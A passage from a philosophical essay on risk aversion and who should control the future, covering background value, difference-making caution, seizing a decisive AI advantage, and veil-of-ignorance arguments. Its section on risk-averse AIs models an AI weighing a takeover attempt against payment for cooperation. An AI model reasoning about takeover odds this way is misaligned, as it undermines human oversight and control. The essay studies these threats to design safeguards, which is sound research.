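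### What happens to the cautious case for sharing power

The screened ruler is never cruel and has an expected value of 28, but a chooser with r(p) = p² still prefers calm broad control, which yields a certain 20. If we add independent background value that follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 70, the screened ruler dominates. The middle half of that distribution spans about 97 points, roughly the distance from human extinction to a near-best future. So if we were that unsure about value elsewhere, no degree of caution could justify sharing power in this example.

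Background uncertainty can also favour sharing power. Suppose that seizures of power select for bad people, so that a ruler has only a 10% chance of producing +100, a 60% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −30. His expected value is 7, but a bold chooser whose risk function is the square root of p values him at about 32 and prefers him to a certain 20 from calm broad control. Once the same background uncertainty is added, calm broad control dominates, so the bold chooser has to share power too.

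The theorem does not rank options with equal expected values. One option can dominate another only if its expected value is higher, and adding the same background to both does not change which is higher. The four original prospects have equal expected values, so no background can make one of them dominate another.

The background still makes the choice between broad control and a random ruler less important. Without it, a chooser with r(p) = p² would give up as much as 20.8 points to have calm broad control instead of the random ruler. With a Laplace background of scale 1,000, she would give up only about 0.5. She still prefers broad control, but a slightly higher expected value from the random ruler would change her mind. If broad control risks conflict, the background also brings her preference closer to a ranking by expected value. Without a background, she prefers one ruler once the chance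 of a conflict worth −100 passes about 18.7%. As the background widens, this threshold approaches 20%, where the expected values are equal.

### Is there enough value elsewhere?

Tarsney argues that the middle half of our probability distribution over the universe's total value spans at least the equivalent of a billion human lives, and perhaps vastly more. A range of a billion lives is wide enough to make the risk small when choosing between charities, but far too narrow when choosing who controls the future, which may settle all the value that originates on Earth from now on. Bostrom has suggested that our descendants could live the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If a future that good scores 100, a billion lives is worth only 10⁻⁴¹ of a point.

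The history of life on Earth adds too little background uncertainty to make much difference. Tarsney estimates that more than 10²¹ vertebrates have lived, and we know little about whether their lives were good or bad on average. But even if each of them counted for as much as a human, this uncertainty would be negligible beside 10⁵² lives. Tarsney also includes later decisions on Earth in the background for everyday choices, but a permanent ruler would control those decisions. Someone who values only humanity and its descendants therefore has almost no background uncertainty left.

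For everyone else, a sufficient background would have to come from civilisations beyond our reach. The size of the universe doesn't rule this out. Tarsney cites a study that found, with 99% confidence, that the universe is at least about 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe, and nobody has established an upper limit. Under one prior from cosmology, each eightfold increase in size divides the probability that a finite universe is at least that large by four. This gives much heavier tails than a Laplace distribution. Tarsney adds that giving any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution makes a chooser's overall distribution heavy-tailed. Dominance can rank options even when the tails are so heavy that the total has no expected value. He mostly sets aside the possibility that the universe is infinite, because there is no agreed way to compare infinite totals.

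However, a background can have heavy tails without being wide, and we don't know how common life is. Suppose there is some chance that nothing of value exists elsewhere, and that otherwise the background follows a Laplace distribution. If that chance is above about 1.6%, the screened ruler cannot dominate calm broad control, however wide the Laplace distribution is. In an empty universe, sharing power would guarantee a total of 20, and a chooser who cares enough about that guarantee can prefer sharing power.

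A less extreme chooser has to be much more confident that the universe is otherwise empty before rejecting the screened ruler. If value elsewhere is extremely uncertain whenever there is any, someone with r(p) = p² prefers the screened ruler unless the chance of an otherwise empty universe is above about 75%. So the theorem assumes something few people could be sure of, but background uncertainty may still persuade many moderately cautious choosers to follow expected value.

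### Is it independent?

We are unsure which kinds of minds matter, and this affects the value of both our own future and alien civilisations. If digital minds feel nothing, for example, both could be worth much less than we hope. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether a gamble dominates if it scales both values by the same factor. The gamble of +120 or −100 dominates against a background with a scale of 1,000, and it would still dominate if everything were worth a tenth as much. It would therefore dominate even if we didn't know which of these was true.

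A problem arises when the same facts determine whether the gamble and the background are good or bad. Perhaps the kinds of minds that most advanced civilisations create have lives worse than no life at all. Or perhaps secure power corrupts any kind of mind, so alien rulers tend to be cruel if ours would be. In the extreme case, the gamble yields +120 exactly when the background is positive and −100 exactly when it is negative. It then makes the worst totals worse at every scale, so it never dominates. With r(p) = p², it lowers the REU by 45, just as it does with no background.

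Partial dependence can also prevent dominance, since even a slight tendency for bad results to coincide may make the worst totals more likely. How alien civilisations turn out probably depends partly on local accidents and partly on facts about minds and morality that hold everywhere, and we cannot measure either part.

### Judging a risk together with other risks

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson gives two related arguments for boldness that don't depend on aliens. He considers a social planner offered an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. With r(p) = p², one such gamble is worth −0.25, so she refuses it. Two independent gambles together are worth −0.125, but three are worth about 0.09, so she should accept a bundle of three. A bundle of 100 has an expected gain of 50 and only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss.

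Public policies rarely come in bundles, so this argument works only if the planner treats a series of decisions as one. If she judges each gamble separately, she will refuse the last one. Knowing this, she will also refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. She can avoid this by sticking to a plan even when she would prefer to deviate, which some philosophers consider irrational, or by passing laws that bind her and her successors.

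Stefánsson's other argument avoids this problem by counting only risks that society faces anyway. In his example, the planner expects total future wellbeing to be about 100, but thinks it could be anywhere from −5 to 205. She accepts the small gamble because its stakes are small compared with the risks she already faces, so it raises the REU of this future from 62.0 to 62.3. Unlike in Tarsney's cases, the gamble doesn't dominate, since it lowers the worst possible total from −5 to −6.

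A permanent ruler meets few of the conditions that Stefánsson attaches to these arguments. The planner must be able to stop a harmful policy, and a loss must not cause a catastrophe or prevent her from taking later gambles. The policy also must not create a group powerful enough to keep a bad result in place. For example, Sweden opened its school system to private providers in the 1990s, and Stefánsson reports that most experts now seem to think this did harm overall. Attempts to limit the providers' profits have mostly failed, partly because the providers lobby against them. A ruler with loyal AI systems would be far better placed to keep himself in power. Stefánsson adds that a planner who expects a good series of future gambles should be more careful about extinction, because it would end the series.

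### One choice, or many like it?

Some philosophers argue that caution makes little difference over a lifetime of decisions. Zhao claims in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. With enough independent gambles, the average result is almost certain to be close to the expected one.

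In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson replies that this leaves out many important decisions. Cautious theories can still rank options differently from expected value theory when the options have equal expected values, the stakes are very high, few decisions remain, or the chooser has certain attitudes to risk. The choice of who controls the future has very high stakes and could be the last major decision people make together.

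The number of repetitions needed can also be very large. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. He writes that a chooser with r(p) = p² would prefer the gamble if she faced the choice at least 11 times, but this appears to be a mistake. Eleven gambles have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, and their REU is about 1.1 cures, while choosing the certain option 11 times cures 11 people. She would need about 320,000 repetitions by the REU formula.

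The screened ruler needs far fewer, because his advantage in expected value is larger. If six worlds faced the choice between a screened ruler and calm broad control, with independent results, a chooser with r(p) = p² would want screened rulers in all six, whereas with five worlds she would still want calm broad control in all of them. We have only one world to decide about, but *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) describes how our choice might count as many.

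Wilkinson's argument assumes *evidential decision theory*, the view that we should judge an act partly by what it is evidence for. A vast or infinite universe probably contains many beings who think somewhat as we do and face similar choices. If we take a risk, that is some evidence that more of them take it too. An evidential decision theorist who cares about total value should therefore judge her choice as if she were making it many times over. Wilkinson concludes that with enough of these beings, even a risk-averse person should in practice choose the option with the higher expected value. A *causal decision theorist* considers only what her act would bring about, so she must treat what happens in other civilisations as background.

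Neither approach solves the problem of shared causes. Stefánsson's three gambles are worth about 0.09 together if they are independent, but −0.75 if they all win or all lose. Six screened rulers who were certain to turn out alike would have an REU of 81.6, against 120 for six worlds that shared power, so the cautious chooser would again prefer sharing.

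## Difference-making risk aversion: whether an actor should seize a decisive AI advantage

A cautious observer can rank futures without asking who brings them about. But the head of an AI company or a government who gains a *decisive advantage*, a lead in AI large enough to override everyone else, must choose whether to take control or leave power where it is. She may care less about how well the future goes than about whether she makes it worse. This concern, known as difference-making risk aversion, isn't affected by value in distant galaxies. It usually favors leaving power where it is, but it can also lead her to reject an option that is better for the world on any view of risk.

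### Comparing the world with and without the act

The difference an act makes is the value of the world with the act minus its value without it. An actor who is unsure what the world is like must calculate this difference separately for each possible state of the world. Suppose the leader of an AI company doesn't know whether new weapons will favour attackers or defenders, and thinks the two are equally likely. If attack is easier, nations that share power will destroy humanity, but she could prevent this by controlling all the weapons. If defence is easier, a free world will flourish, but her emergency rule would stifle it.

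| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| She refrains | 0 | 100 |
| She seizes control | 101 | 1 |
| Difference made by seizing | +101 | −99 |

Refraining makes no difference in either state, so its REU is 0. With r(p) = p², the REU of the differences made by seizing is −99 + 0.25 × 200 = −49, so she refrains.

If seizing the advantage could do as much harm as good, an actor who is risk-averse about the difference she makes will do it only if her chance of success is above 71%, or above 79% with r(p) = p³. An actor who considers only the worst case will not seize it if there is any chance of making things worse.

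A person can do a good deed without making a positive difference in this sense. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe Jacinta and Abdullah, who both see a child drowning in a pond that has room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. She has a large direct impact but makes things worse than if she had stayed on the bank. An AI company that races to build a dangerous system before an equally careful rival can make the same mistake, if its leaders assume that none of the good they do with the system would have happened otherwise.

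### Turning down the better prospect

In the example, the world is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 if the leader refrains from seizing control, and 1 or 101 if she seizes it. Seizing stochastically dominates refraining, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer it, however risk-averse they are. With the risk function r(p) = p², the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of total value is 26 for seizing and 25 for refraining.

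She refuses because her rule would do badly exactly when the world would otherwise have done well. She counts that outcome as a loss of 99, although it is slightly better than the outcome of refraining in the other state. She would refuse even if her rule were worth 66 instead of 1 when defence is easier, although seizing would then have an expected value of 83.5, against 50 for refraining.

Greaves and colleagues prove the general point with a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. She can also choose one of these options:

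| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If x is positive, B is better than C, because it gives the same result on heads and a better one on tails. A and C offer the same chances of the same totals, so a benevolent person should be indifferent between them. She should therefore prefer B to A. But A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B might make none, so anyone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes will choose A when x is small enough. With r(p) = p², she chooses A whenever x is below 20.

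She would still seize control if doing so were better both when attack is easier and when defence is easier, because both differences would then be positive. She therefore avoids the cruder mistake of rejecting an option that is better in every state.

Caution about differences and caution about total value give the same result when the alternative is certain. If refraining guarantees calm broad control, worth 20, putting the random ruler in power is 20.8 points worse on either approach. The two approaches diverge when the world would be uncertain anyway. For example, with an independent background of scale 70, the screened ruler dominates calm broad control. But the difference he makes still has an REU of −6.4, so a chooser who is cautious about differences rejects him regardless of the background.

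Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences can't come from pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better. They leave open whether something else could justify the preferences. They trace them to people's common desire for their own lives to be meaningful, since a sacrifice that achieves nothing seems to add no meaning. The same desire can also make someone wish for a worse disaster. Jon, another of their characters, hopes that a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 would die instead of one. A leader who wants above all to be the person who saved humanity might similarly hope that humanity is in danger.

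### Careful actors who do badly together

In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, equivalent to losing x lives. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed.

Suppose Rio and Renzo are AI companies, and the risky projects are two methods for keeping AI under control that rest on opposite assumptions, one of which must be right. If both companies choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. But each company considers only the difference it makes itself. With r(p) = p², it values the risky project at 1 and the safe one at 2 − x, so it chooses the safe one whenever x is below 1. If x is 0.9, the two companies together save 2.2 lives instead of 4.

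Benevolent people can also fail as a group, but Greaves and colleagues distinguish those failures from this one. Two friends may miss each other at lunch because each is wrong about where the other is going. Or they may both go for pizza although both prefer curry, because each correctly expects the other to choose pizza. People who disagree about the odds can also choose badly as a group. In these cases, better information or a conversation would help. Rio and Renzo can know everything about each other's plans and still do worse than they could have, solely because of their preferences.

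This leads to a precise test. A combination of choices is stable if nobody would want to change their own choice given what the others do. Preferences fail the test if, in some situation where everyone agrees about the odds, every stable combination produces less good than some other combination would, whichever state is actual. People who maximise the same expected value always pass, while people who are averse to risk in the difference they make do not. The test is a little too strict, since people who care about total value can also fail it if they are cautious to different degrees, and Greaves and colleagues accept that it might need an exception for them.

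Ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes causes a similar problem. Bussaba and Rochana can each bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on one with unknown proportions. One of them wins on red and the other on black. A winning bet saves ten lives if placed on the known urn and slightly more if placed on the unknown one. If both bet on the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so slightly more than ten lives are certain to be saved. But both may choose the known urn because each dislikes not knowing her own odds of winning.

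Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. That would be a sensible aim for AI companies working on safety. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only two people, and suspect that widening it leads back to caring about how good the world is.

### What counts as doing nothing

Which option the leader's caution favours depends on what she compares her options with. If sharing power is the default, she shares it. But if her company has already begun to take control and the seizure will go ahead unless she intervenes, intervening makes a difference of −101 if attack is easier and +99 if defence is easier, so she lets the seizure happen. She might also compare her options with halting her company's work, after which a rival would take over and produce a future worth −30 in either state. The table gives the REU of the difference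 each option makes, with r(p) = p².

| What counts as doing nothing | Sharing power | Seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing power | 0 | −49 |
| Letting a seizure already under way continue | −51 | 0 |
| Halting work, so that a rival takes over | 55 | 56 |

The options and their results are the same in every row. When one of the options is the default, she sticks with it. When the default is worth the same in both states, she ranks the options by total value and narrowly prefers to seize control. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, and note that these preferences face a further problem if it doesn't.

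"Doing nothing" often has no clear meaning for an AI company. Its leaders could stop training new models, continue at the present pace, or follow a plan they made last year, and each of these could count as doing nothing. Anyone who wants to justify a seizure can compare it with whichever option makes it look best.

Comparison with a rival is especially dangerous when the rival reasons in the same way. Suppose each of two companies values its own rule at 10, the other's at −30 and shared power at 20. If each expects the other to seize control, each will compare its own attempt with a world worth −30. If both try, they might start a war worth −100; otherwise, each is equally likely to win. With r(p) = p², each company would accept up to about a 6% chance of war rather than give in. Caution about total value would lead to the same result, because each company is certain that the other will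 rule if it gives in. Both would prefer to share power, so, like the friends who wanted curry, they could avoid this outcome if each could be sure of what the other would do. A phone call is enough for the friends, but the companies would need some way to check that neither was preparing to take over.

### Attempts to repair the view

*Better difference-making views*, a forum essay by a consequentialist with some sympathy for difference-making risk aversion, objects that the standard version favours inaction in almost every situation. Through a long chain of small effects, any act might cause a tornado or prevent one that would have happened if the actor had stayed at home. Even if the two are equally likely, a cautious actor gives more weight to the tornado she might cause, so she stays at home.

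The essay suggests several changes, one of which is to measure the difference in both directions and subtract. In the example, seizing control scores −49 when sharing is the default, and sharing scores −51 when seizing is the default, so seizing comes out ahead by 2. But with r(p) = p², this method always gives exactly twice the difference in expected value, so it removes the risk aversion along with the bias towards the default.

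Another suggestion is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare outcomes of the same rank. The worst result of refraining is 0 and the worst result of seizing is 1, while the best results are 100 and 101. Seizing is better by 1 in both comparisons, so the leader seizes control. This method never selects a stochastically dominated option. But it no longer compares what happens with what would have happened in the same circumstances, which was the point of caring about differences. It also makes background value matter again, since outcomes are ranked by the total value of the world.

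An actor could instead give less than proportional weight to large gains as well as large losses. She would then be less likely to avoid acting for fear of doing harm, though she would still compare every option with a default. Or she could treat each option as the default in turn and combine the results. The ranking of two options might then depend on whether a third was available, and according to the essay, some versions favor long shots even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

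### Can the caution be justified as it is?

Defenders of difference-making risk aversion argue that we usually know more about what our own acts will change than about how much value the whole world contains, so it may be wise to concentrate on the part we understand. Parents do something similar when they look after their own children rather than all children equally. The argument is reasonable for a charity distributing bed nets, but much less convincing for someone seizing control of the world. That act changes almost everything, so estimating the difference it makes is as hard as estimating the total value.

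The practical argument also needs a way to avoid dominated choices. If the value of the rest of the world is independent of what an act achieves, an option can't be dominated by one with a worse worst case. The leader can't assume this independence, because the success of her rule and the fate of the world without her both depend on whether attack or defence is easier.

Other defences hold that making a difference matters in itself. Many people think killing is worse than letting someone die, and blame a drunk driver who hits a child more than one who gets home safely by luck. By this reasoning, a leader who takes over and ruins the future has done something worse than one who stood by while others ruined it. Some people also think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain equal happiness, and a world might likewise be better for having improved. But these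 intuitions don't obviously support refusing an act that gives everyone better prospects. Greaves and colleagues think someone who seeks meaning through benevolence should find more of it in actual benevolence.

### Does fragile value justify seeking power?

In its essay on compromise, Forethought rejects, for most people, the conclusion that anyone with the right values should gain as much power as possible. That conclusion can seem to follow if only a narrow range of futures is near-best and other people are unlikely to aim for one.

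Its calculation begins with a world where people's values hardly converge. Someone there has a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to achieve one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she had all the power. By seeking power throughout her life, she might increase her share a hundredfold. The future would then achieve a millionth of that value, a gain of about one part in a million.

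If values converge widely, the future is worth far more to begin with. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would achieve 10% of the possible value if it did. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 would then add as much value as the hundredfold increase in power would if values didn't converge widely. Forethought thinks a dedicated person can do better than that without seeking power. She should therefore act mainly as if values converge, since her best options achieve more if they do.

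Forethought makes an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, as a decisive advantage would allow. In the world without convergence, even a 1% chance of gaining all power is worth about 10,000 times as much as the hundredfold increase. So the calculation gives ordinary people a good reason not to seek power, but gives the few who might take over little reason to hold back.

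Difference-making caution may not restrain them either. Suppose a seizure has an 80% chance of producing a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of producing one worth −30. With r(p) = p², a leader refrains only if she thinks the world would otherwise be worth more than about 53. If she believes that everyone else's values would lead to a nearly worthless future, she has little to lose by her own standards and won't refrain, so this kind of caution works best on leaders who already think well of other people.

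Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds reasons that still apply to such a leader. People who try to take a larger share for themselves meet resistance, while people who try to make everyone better off find allies. She may also use power less nobly than she now expects. A leader who is 80% sure that she would rule well should therefore ask whether people who felt equally sure in the past were right 80% of the time. If only 60% were right, her chance of success is below the 71% she would need when the possible harm is as large as the possible good.

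Forethought doesn't consider these reasons decisive. The movements to abolish slavery and win votes for women had to gain influence before they could change anything. Forethought recommends institutions that distribute power and methods, such as public argument, that work better for people who are right. A secret seizure of control fits neither recommendation, because it can succeed whether or not the leader's values are good.

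### Training AI systems not to gamble for control

The actor that could seize control might also be an AI system. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about the resources they own and paying them to cooperate. Such an AI would be cautious about its own wealth rather than about the good or harm it does, so its caution could protect people even if it had bad values.

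Imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. Forethought therefore recommends giving AI systems a utility function that rises more and more slowly with wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

If w is in dollars and α is 0.01, owning the universe has a utility of practically 1, and having a few hundred dollars has nearly the same utility. Suppose the AI expects a failed takeover to leave it with nothing and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. A takeover attempt has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperation is better if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, which is true when the payment x is about $394, or roughly ten cents a day when spread over time.

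Buchak's kind of caution, which ranks options the same way whatever the size of the stakes, would not let people secure a deal by promising so little. An AI with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to resources would value a takeover attempt as much as a guaranteed quarter of the universe. But it would also discount the 51% chance of receiving what it was promised, so people would have to promise it about 96% of the universe.

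The exact degree of risk aversion, α, matters less than one might expect. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would rise to about $3.94 million, which people might still be able to afford for a very capable AI. If α were much larger, the AI might prefer stealing a few dollars with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment. But no payment is enough if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. The proposal therefore targets powerful AI systems whose takeover attempts would still have a real chance of failing. Forethought hopes these systems could help with safety research before more powerful ones arrive.

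Training is the weakest part of the plan. Developers can only afford to train AI systems on choices between small sums, but the systems must remain cautious when they could gain control of the universe. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, using a small language model, Qwen3-8B. A model that size can't take over anything, so its answers about enormous gambles are limited evidence of what a system with a real opportunity would do. Forethought also warns that training for caution might change an AI's character in unexpected ways, and that outsiders might try to hire the AI for their own purposes.

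Forethought suggests that this kind of risk aversion is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. Most people with comfortable lives have a lot to lose and would gain little from owning a galaxy. If this explanation is right, guaranteeing rival companies and governments a decent share of the future could make them less willing to gamble for all of it. The guarantee would do little to deter a leader who values resources linearly, because that leader always has a use for more.

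### Duties not to dominate others

Someone may refuse to seize control because she thinks ruling people without their consent is wrong. Greaves and colleagues point out that many moral theories include duties like this, which limit what a person may do to promote the good. For example, a duty not to kill can forbid killing one innocent person even to stop others from killing several.

A duty not to dominate others would explain the leader's restraint better than risk aversion does. If her rule were certain to make the world slightly better, difference-making risk aversion would lead her to take over. The duty would still forbid it, because people under even a kind ruler have no say and depend on his staying kind. The duty also doesn't depend on which option counts as doing nothing. It would require a leader who inherited a seizure already under way to stop it, even though her fear of making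 things worse would lead her to let it continue.

The case is harder if a rival might take over. The duty allows her to resist him, warn the public and help others defend themselves, but on a strict view she may not rule everyone herself to keep him out. Many people would make an exception to prevent extinction or permanent tyranny. Even then, she would have to show that nothing less domineering would prevent it, which is a much stricter test than having good odds.

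## Choosing for everyone: the veil of ignorance and other people's attitudes to risk

A leader who thinks it wrong to dominate others has a reason to share power whatever her attitude to risk. The argument for pluralism doesn't assume that domination is wrong, but its third premise is that we should be risk-averse about total value. Buchak's theory permits both risk aversion and boldness. However, a bold leader would be gambling with everyone else's future as well as her own, and some philosophers think we should be more careful with other people's lives than with our own.

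### Three rules behind the veil

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both judged institutions by asking what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, where nobody knows who they will turn out to be. Harsanyi imagined people choosing "without knowing their own social and economic positions" or their own talents (quoted in Kariv and Zame 2009, *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*). Even a selfish person would then have to consider everyone's interests, because she might end up in anyone's place.

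Suppose ten people must choose between a ruler and shared control. Under the ruler, one person has a life worth 100 and the other nine have lives worth 10. Under shared control, everyone has a life worth 18. These numbers measure how well each person's life goes, not the value of whole futures.

Harsanyi assumed that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, so they choose the society with the highest average utility. Rawls denied that they could assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He thought they should make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as *maximin*. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but has people maximise risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

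| Rule | One ruler | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's average | 19 | 18 |
| Rawls's maximin | 10 | 18 |
| Buchak's REU, with r(p) = p² | 10.9 | 18 |

Under the ruler, everyone gets at least 10, and a tenth of the people get 90 more. If r(p) = p², the extra 90 has a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, so it adds 0.9 and the REU is 10.9. Harsanyi's rule favours the ruler only narrowly, so if r(p) = p^k, any k above about 1.05 is enough to favour sharing.

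With r(p) = p², the worst-off of ten people counts 19 times as much as the best-off, but the best-off still counts for something. If the nine subjects had lives worth 17, this rule would favour having a ruler once the best-off person's life was worth more than 117, whereas maximin would favour sharing however good that life became. Buchak argues that a society owes an explanation to anyone who would have done better under another arrangement, and a stronger one to those who are worse off. But she doubts that better-off people could easily accept losing 2,000 units so that others could gain 10.

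Rawls wanted a society to secure everyone's basic liberties first and to apply maximin only afterwards. So before comparing how well anyone lived, he would probably reject a ruler whom nobody could remove.

Buchak adopts Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances without defending it. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that people behind the veil would need to know how many people would belong to each social class under every principle they considered. He finds it implausible that they could know this for every principle. It would be at least as hard to know for a society transformed by advanced AI.

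### Uncertainty about one's place and about the outcome

In the example of the ten people, both outcomes are certain. The ruler would produce a total value of 190 and shared control 180, so someone risk-averse only about total value would choose the ruler. The veil favours sharing here because people don't know which place they will occupy.

In the real choice of who controls the future, it is also uncertain how things will turn out for everybody. Suppose shared control has a 50% chance of giving everyone a life worth 20 and a 50% chance of leading to a war that leaves everyone with a life worth 0. Under a ruler, it is certain that half the people would get 20 and the other half 0. A person behind the veil has a 50% chance of 20 in both cases, but the two kinds of caution favour different options.

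| Chooser, with r(p) = p² where she is cautious | Shared control | One ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Not cautious | 10 | 10 |
| Cautious only about her place | 10 | 5 |
| Cautious only about the outcome for everyone | 5 | 10 |
| Cautious about both | 5 | 5 |

Someone could reasonably treat these uncertainties differently. If half the people do badly, the others might be able to help them, but if a disaster strikes everyone, nobody would be able to help.

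In her article, Buchak avoids this complication by considering only policies whose outcomes are certain. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), by the philosopher Jacob Nebel, argues that the veil leads to a particular way of extending her rule to uncertain outcomes, one that can guarantee a worse distribution and can override preferences that everyone shares.

We can construct an example of the first problem by treating uncertainty about one's place and about the outcome as a single lottery. Suppose there is an even chance of an economic boom. With the boom, everyone gets 10 under shared control and 9.9 under a ruler. Without it, everyone gets 2 under shared control, while a ruler gives half the people 7 and the other half nothing. With r(p) = p², Buchak's rule ranks shared control higher both with the boom, by 10 to 9.9, and without it, by 2 to 1.75. But a person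 behind the veil who doesn't know her place or whether the boom will come values shared control at 4 and the ruler at about 4.7. She therefore picks the ruler, even though the same rule ranks his distribution lower whether or not the boom comes.

We could avoid this result by ranking the distributions first and then deciding separately how cautious to be about which one we get. But the veil would then support only extra concern for people who are worse off. The third premise of the argument for pluralism, which concerns risks to the total, would still need a defence.

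### A duty of caution

Buchak also offers a principle for deciding on behalf of others. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you don't know whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. If the two injuries are equally likely, he might reasonably choose either treatment for himself. Buchak thinks you should choose ice, because you shouldn't expose him to a risk he might not have taken.

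Under her *Risk Principle*, we should use the other person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She treats other unknown preferences differently. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know which flavour he likes, you may guess or go by what most people prefer. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a risk, she thinks you shouldn't take it for him just because most people would.

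The principle also explains why people behind the veil should be cautious. Buchak has them all adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, though they may take bigger risks with their own lives once the veil lifts. She thinks this fits how people judge real cases. In one health study she cites, people gave the interests of the worst-off about five times as much weight as the interests of the best-off, but most were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

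*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) describes how Buchak extends the principle to future people. Since we don't know their attitudes to risk, she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy, should be very cautious. She suggests that someone can reasonably give the worse half of the possible outcomes up to roughly five times as much weight as the better half. With r(p) = p^k, that upper limit corresponds to a k of about 2.6.

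This much caution clearly favours calm broad control over a random ruler, but anyone with a k above about 1.62 also prefers the random ruler to broad control with conflict. If those were the only two options, a planner who followed Buchak's principle would have to choose the ruler, even if most people would rather risk the conflict.

### Giving cautious people extra weight

Pettigrew considers Buchak's default too strict. Her principle would forbid us to take a risk for someone whose attitude to risk we didn't know, even if there were only a one in a million chance that they would refuse it. Pettigrew would use all the evidence about people's attitudes, but give cautious attitudes more weight than bold ones.

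Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together. Their leader can take them down safely or try for the summit, where a fall would badly injure them all. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back. But he doesn't give cautious people a veto. For example, a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

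One way to combine people's attitudes is to take a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose half the public is risk-neutral, the other half has r(p) = p², and each cautious person counts twice. The random ruler is then worth

1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × (−0.8) ≈ 6.1.

This is still far below the 20 for calm broad control, but it is better than extinction. In the weighted average, extinction would rank above the random ruler only if the cautious half had more than about 96% of the weight. Pettigrew nevertheless thinks most people are risk-averse enough for his argument about hastening extinction to apply even to planners who are not risk-averse themselves.

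His principle covers only decisions that might harm someone. When choosing a holiday for a cautious friend, you may pick a city that might be merely good over one that is sure to be very good. It is unclear whether choosing the screened ruler, who would never be cruel, could count as harm. The ruler has an 80% chance of producing a future worth 10, which is better than extinction but worse than the 20 that people could have had by sharing power. The extra caution applies if harm means making people worse off than they would otherwise have been. It may not apply if harm means giving them bad lives, in which case the ruler's higher expected value could be enough to justify choosing him.

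Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should matter in this way. If those attitudes only reflect how people like to pursue their goals, and not what is good for them, a planner who cares about their welfare may have little reason to adopt them, though an elected representative might have more. They also ask why complaints that a choice was too risky should count for more than complaints that it was too cautious. We could instead give all reasonable attitudes equal weight in an average, or rank one option above another only when it is better under every reasonable attitude.

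The leader of the climbers may simply have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't commit themselves to this duty, but they think it explains common intuitions better. It would allow a surgeon to perform a risky operation that a patient had agreed to, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally was. It would also let us give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Applied to control of the future, it would count against a secret seizure of power, because nobody else would have agreed to the risk. A public that voted to share power would have consented in some sense, but its descendants, who might suffer in a later war, would not have.

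### Respecting people or protecting the total

Respect for other people's attitudes may also require a different calculation from the one in the argument for pluralism. Mogensen shows this with the four gambles from Allais's case. One policy gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, and the other gives them A and D. If both have r(p) = p² and the same utilities as before, both prefer the first policy. Their separate REUs add up to 1.02 under the first and 1.0022 under the second.

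But whichever number comes up, the two policies distribute the same amounts and differ only in who receives them. A planner who cares only about total value has no reason to prefer either, however cautious she is. Mogensen concludes that if we want to respect people's attitudes to risk, we should work out each person's REU first and then combine the results. The argument for pluralism instead applies caution to the total of everyone's welfare.

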